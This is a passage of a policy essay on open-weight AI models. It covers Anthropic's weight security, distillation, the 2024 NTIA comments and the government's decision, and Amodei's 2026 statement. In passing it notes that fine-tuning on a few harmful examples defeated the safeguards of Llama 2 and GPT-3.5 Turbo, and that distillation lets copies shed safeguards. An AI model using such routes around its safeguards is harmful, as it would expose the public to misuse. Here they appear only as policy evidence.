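Strong security protects both the public and Anthropic's income from closed models, and in 2023 the company said it would treat weights as "core intellectual property". Its spending on security is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it thinks its models are. Critics can add that an argument against copies outside the developer's control also discourages free alternatives to Claude.

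The basic claim about control does not depend on Anthropic's motives, and defenders of open release accept it. The conflict of interest matters more where Anthropic must make judgements, such as how dangerous a model is or how much the public would gain from its weights.

Anthropic's guarding of its own weights imposes no duty on anyone who wants to publish a model, whereas a rule against publication would restrict its competitors and would need independent evidence of danger. In the July 2026 statement, Amodei acknowledged that stopping US businesses from using open models would protect US AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his aim. His denial proves little because he is an interested party, but his admission about who would benefit is useful.

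Companies with similar interests have also taken different positions. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon supported an open letter in favour of open-weight models, and Anthropic did not. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models, so selling that access does not by itself determine a company's view. But the supporters also have their own commercial interests, since OpenAI publishes open-weight models as well, and Nvidia, another supporter, sells chips that can run either kind.

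### Distillation without theft

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Limits on copying the weights do not prevent this, because the developer sells the answers. The developer cannot take the answers back once the competitor has collected them.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP committed the company to monitoring for distillation at ASL-2. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.0, saying that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities but that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. The criteria for ASL-3 security in version 2.2 do not mention distillation, and version 3.4 mentions it only in the record of past changes. Anthropic may still monitor for distillation outside the RSP.

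Amodei argued in the July 2026 statement that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. He said it could bring China's best models to within a few months of the leading US ones, but could not make them equal or superior. He gave no measurements to support either claim. If he is right, a developer could lose most of its lead even if nobody steals its weights.

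Weight security would still be worthwhile, because distillation gives a competitor less than theft does. A thief gets the whole model, including knowledge that its safeguards normally block. A competitor that distils it learns only from the answers it receives, so a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon also keeps them out of the new model's training data. The developer can also limit how many answers each account receives and ban suspicious accounts.

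These defences are weaker against the copying of general abilities. Ordinary answers about programming or scientific reasoning may look harmless individually, but thousands of them can improve another model. That model's developer can then add specialist data, leave out the original safeguards and publish the weights.

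## Other answers to NTIA, the government's decision and Anthropic's later position

In six of the 332 comments that NTIA received, the commenters accepted that nobody can reliably recall released weights, though they differed widely on policy. Meta (2024), which publishes the Llama models, said it knew of no technical way to regain control that capable and determined people could not overcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned about humans losing control of advanced AI, called release "an irreversible action". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, wrote that there is "no way to rescind" the publication of an open model. Hugging Face can take files off its own site, but acknowledged that it has much less influence over copies people share directly with one another.

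OpenAI had made the same point with the example of hackers whose access it could cut off only because it held the weights. Castro (2024), director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, did not directly answer NTIA's question about recall, but assumed that determined people would obtain the technology regardless of the law.

Their requests to the government were very different.

| Commenter | What it wanted from government |
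|---|---|
| Castro | No restrictions on open models; rules for specific high-risk uses instead |
| Meta | As few restrictions as possible, no binding rules yet, and money for the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department |
| Hugging Face | Standards, a well-funded standards agency, and voluntary reporting to begin with |
| CDT | Better measurement and monitoring of risks; any rules to be narrow and supported by evidence |
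| OpenAI | A voluntary approach and better tests, with developers assessing only the costliest models, open or closed |
| MIRI | Audits of developers, and power to prevent releases that are not in the public's interest |

### Why they disagreed

MIRI placed the burden of proof on developers, saying they should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It thought the systems of 2024 were probably not capable of catastrophe, but it worried that people keep finding new abilities in a model after release, through better prompts, fine-tuning or software that lets the model use tools. A model could therefore pass its tests and become dangerous later, when nobody could withdraw it. MIRI also said that no existing method could rule out dangerous capabilities, so its standard, applied strictly, could keep a powerful but harmless model closed indefinitely.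 It acknowledged that keeping models closed would hamper outside researchers, who learn a lot from open ones, and proposed giving them limited access to closed models.

CDT placed the burden of proof on the government, arguing that nobody had clearly demonstrated a marginal risk from AI models in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said the main obstacles to a biological attack seemed to be materials and logistics, so the government might achieve more by screening orders for synthetic DNA than by restricting information. CDT also doubted that closed models were much safer. It cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely defeated the safeguards of both.

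Even so, CDT accepted that irreversibility was relevant. Microsoft tightened the filters on its image generator after people used it to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs blocked the account of someone who had used its tool to clone President Biden's voice for automated phone calls. The developer of an open model could not have done either. CDT treated this as one part of the comparison between open and closed models, whereas MIRI treated it as a reason to forbid a release until the developer could justify it.

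CDT also raised a legal obstacle to licensing. US courts have treated software code as speech, and a rule requiring a government licence before publication would probably count as a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to weights. CDT conceded that people cannot read weights as programmers read code, but argued that weights might still qualify because people use them to produce text and images. It advised that penalties after publication would be more likely to survive in court than a licensing requirement. Penalties may deter a developer, but they cannot retrieve a dangerous model after its release, which makes them weaker than a licence here. CDT thought a licensing scheme would have a better chance in court if it had clear criteria, deadlines for decisions and quick access to a judge.

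Castro saw the difficulty of containing a technology as a reason not to restrict it. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free encryption program, and the US government investigated him for breaking export controls before dropping the case. Castro argued that the controls had not kept strong encryption from criminals but had made it harder for US companies and citizens to protect themselves. In his view, restrictions on open models would fail in the same way, because the United States can do little about models developed and released abroad.

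The comparison is weaker for the most capable models. One programmer could write PGP, but OpenAI expected the models that most needed assessment to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A government can identify the few companies able to spend that much, though perhaps not for long. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if computing prices stayed the same, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.6 million four years later. MIRI therefore wanted regulators to be able to lower their computing thresholds quickly.

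Meta shared Castro's concern about foreign competition and added that closed models can leak, so developers should plan for their weights to become public. Because Meta knew of no way to regain control of public weights, it relied heavily on assessment before release. It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model, because people might use it to impersonate others. MIRI also depended on a judgement made before release, but the two disagreed about who should make it. Meta wanted developers to decide and considered it premature for the government to require particular tests. MIRI did not trust developers to decide alone, because competition might lead them to neglect safety.

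Hugging Face was less concerned about very large models. It considered fake intimate images the most serious and pressing new risk, and said the most worrying models were far too small to meet the proposed thresholds. It also described how hosting sites can exert limited control by adding warnings, requiring people to request access, or removing a model, which greatly reduces how many people find it. For example, Hugging Face had restricted GPT-4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text. Such measures may stop a casual user, though probably not an intelligence service.

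OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models from assessments for catastrophic risk because they seemed unlikely to be dangerous and testing could use up much of a small developer's budget. For a future open model that did pose severe risks, it suggested strengthening society's defences, since today's leading capabilities would eventually spread anyway. A developer might delay the release and give operators of power grids or water systems early access so they could fix their software. In the earlier invented example comparing release with waiting, the only benefit of delay was that it could reveal a danger. Under OpenAI's proposal, delay would also give defenders time to reduce the harm from a model that will become public regardless.

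### Where Anthropic stood in 2024

No Anthropic submission is on record, so the best guide to its position is its March 2024 post on third-party testing, which places it somewhere between OpenAI and MIRI. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to test both open and closed models, with a focus on the most computationally intensive ones, and thought the models already available were safe to release. But OpenAI supported a voluntary approach, while Anthropic expected the law eventually to require outside testing. Anthropic was less certain than MIRI that future models would be dangerous.

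MIRI told NTIA that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy it would not be appropriate to publish the weights of sufficiently powerful models. This goes slightly further than the policy did. Anthropic had warned only that its standard for such models might be impossible to meet after a release, and the policy covered only Anthropic's own models. MIRI's reading is evidence of how others understood the company, but not that Anthropic wanted the government to impose the same rule on everyone.

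### What NTIA decided

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or leave open models alone and perhaps promote them. NTIA chose monitoring. It accepted that developers cannot withdraw access to released weights, but found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

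NTIA opposed an immediate ban partly because it would prevent researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they lacked. It opposed a hands-off policy because officials would then be less able to understand new dangers or develop ways to reduce them. The plan it recommended had three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** Officials would list possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk they would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance how they might respond. A warning sign could be technical, such as a new ability in AI agents, or social, such as easier access to materials needed for an attack.
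2. **Evaluate it.** They would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and track how far open models were behind closed ones.
3. **Act if necessary.** If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could limit the public to hosted versions of a model or, at the extreme, block public access altogether. NTIA said such restrictions should require significant evidence.

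Irreversibility most influenced which warning signs NTIA's plan used. NTIA wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove. It recommended auditing some closed models to get early warning of such capabilities, and making the audits compulsory where appropriate and where the law allowed.

NTIA also warned against relying on size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order. Yet on several benchmarks it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which was large enough to count.

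The plan was close to what CDT had requested, though NTIA left open the possibility of restrictions like those MIRI wanted. Its weakness was that officials still had to develop the thresholds, and NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Until the government had both, developers could continue to publish weights much as before.

### After the change of administration

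On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, under which NTIA had made its recommendations. Those recommendations had never been binding.

The new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left decisions about releasing weights to developers and said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that these models help start-ups and academic researchers, and that the United States would gain influence if American ones became global standards. It also gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan came closest to promoting openness, one of the three approaches NTIA had considered a year earlier.

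Some of the monitoring continued under the Action Plan, which directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks. But the plan set no threshold at which the government would restrict open weights. Officials might still learn that a model was dangerous and have no agreed procedure for stopping its publication.

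### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The ban would have applied to the use of weights that were already public, whereas NTIA had examined whether to stop developers from publishing weights.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026), more than 50 technology companies, including Meta, backed the open letter that Anthropic did not sign. The signatories urged policymakers against broad limits on open-weight models, arguing that open weights improve access and competition and give customers more control. Some industry critics accused Anthropic of favouring restrictions that would hurt Chinese competitors.

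Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He repeated that developers cannot withdraw weights after release and can hardly monitor their use, so open models may carry more risk than closed ones. But he thought the reported ban would do nothing about that risk, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A rule that only law-abiding companies follow does not keep public weights from criminals. Castro had made a similar argument about encryption in 2024.

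Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He said the Trump administration had moved towards testing in recent months.

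Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. This is the least developed part of his proposal. If China refused, the United States could test American models while people everywhere kept downloading untested Chinese ones. Restricting chips might delay those models but would not make them safer.

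### Attackers and defenders

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and can strengthen competition. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Amodei's example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right about the difference in speed, giving both sides the same model would favour the attacker.

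In 2024, CDT gave reasons to expect a different balance in software, where defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and then repair them. It argued that policymakers should not assume open models would help attackers more, though it did not claim they would certainly help defenders more. CDT was also more optimistic about biology, because AI can help researchers detect outbreaks and develop treatments, and an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. Amodei's example depends on models reducing the need for that skill. A single assumption about whether attackers or defenders benefit more is therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of misuse.

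Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack or find a software flaw. They are less useful for predicting how quickly a health service will distribute a vaccine or how many companies will install a patch, which also affect the balance. Officials would have to combine the test results with a judgement about how strong the defences are.

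### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei's warning about irreversibility hardly changed between his Senate testimony and the 2026 statement. The company also consistently supported applying the same tests to open and closed models.

Anthropic's position on mandatory testing changed more. In 2023, Amodei said Congress could make safety tests mandatory for all models. In March 2024, Anthropic expected the law to require tests eventually, but it emphasised government funding and a minimal policy. By July 2026, it wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, preferably worldwide. This was firmer than the 2024 position but narrower than the 2023 one, because it exempted weaker models.

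Amodei also ranked the dangers differently in 2026. His 2023 Senate testimony concentrated on biological weapons. In 2026 his main concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States, and he considered it irrelevant whether that government published the weights. Misuse by others, including biological attacks, came second. He wrote that he had held these positions for many years, which may be true, but this order of priority is not apparent from his testimony.

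The documented statements from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with Amodei's denial. Neither his testimony nor Anthropic's post on testing called for a ban on all open-weight models. But he did not say in 2026 what should happen to an open model that fails a mandatory test. As with Anthropic's 2024 proposal, the test would offer little protection unless someone could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic can therefore oppose a general ban and still support a system that would prevent the release of particular open models. Critics who fear such a system have a reasonable concern, even if they are wrong that Anthropic asked for a ban.
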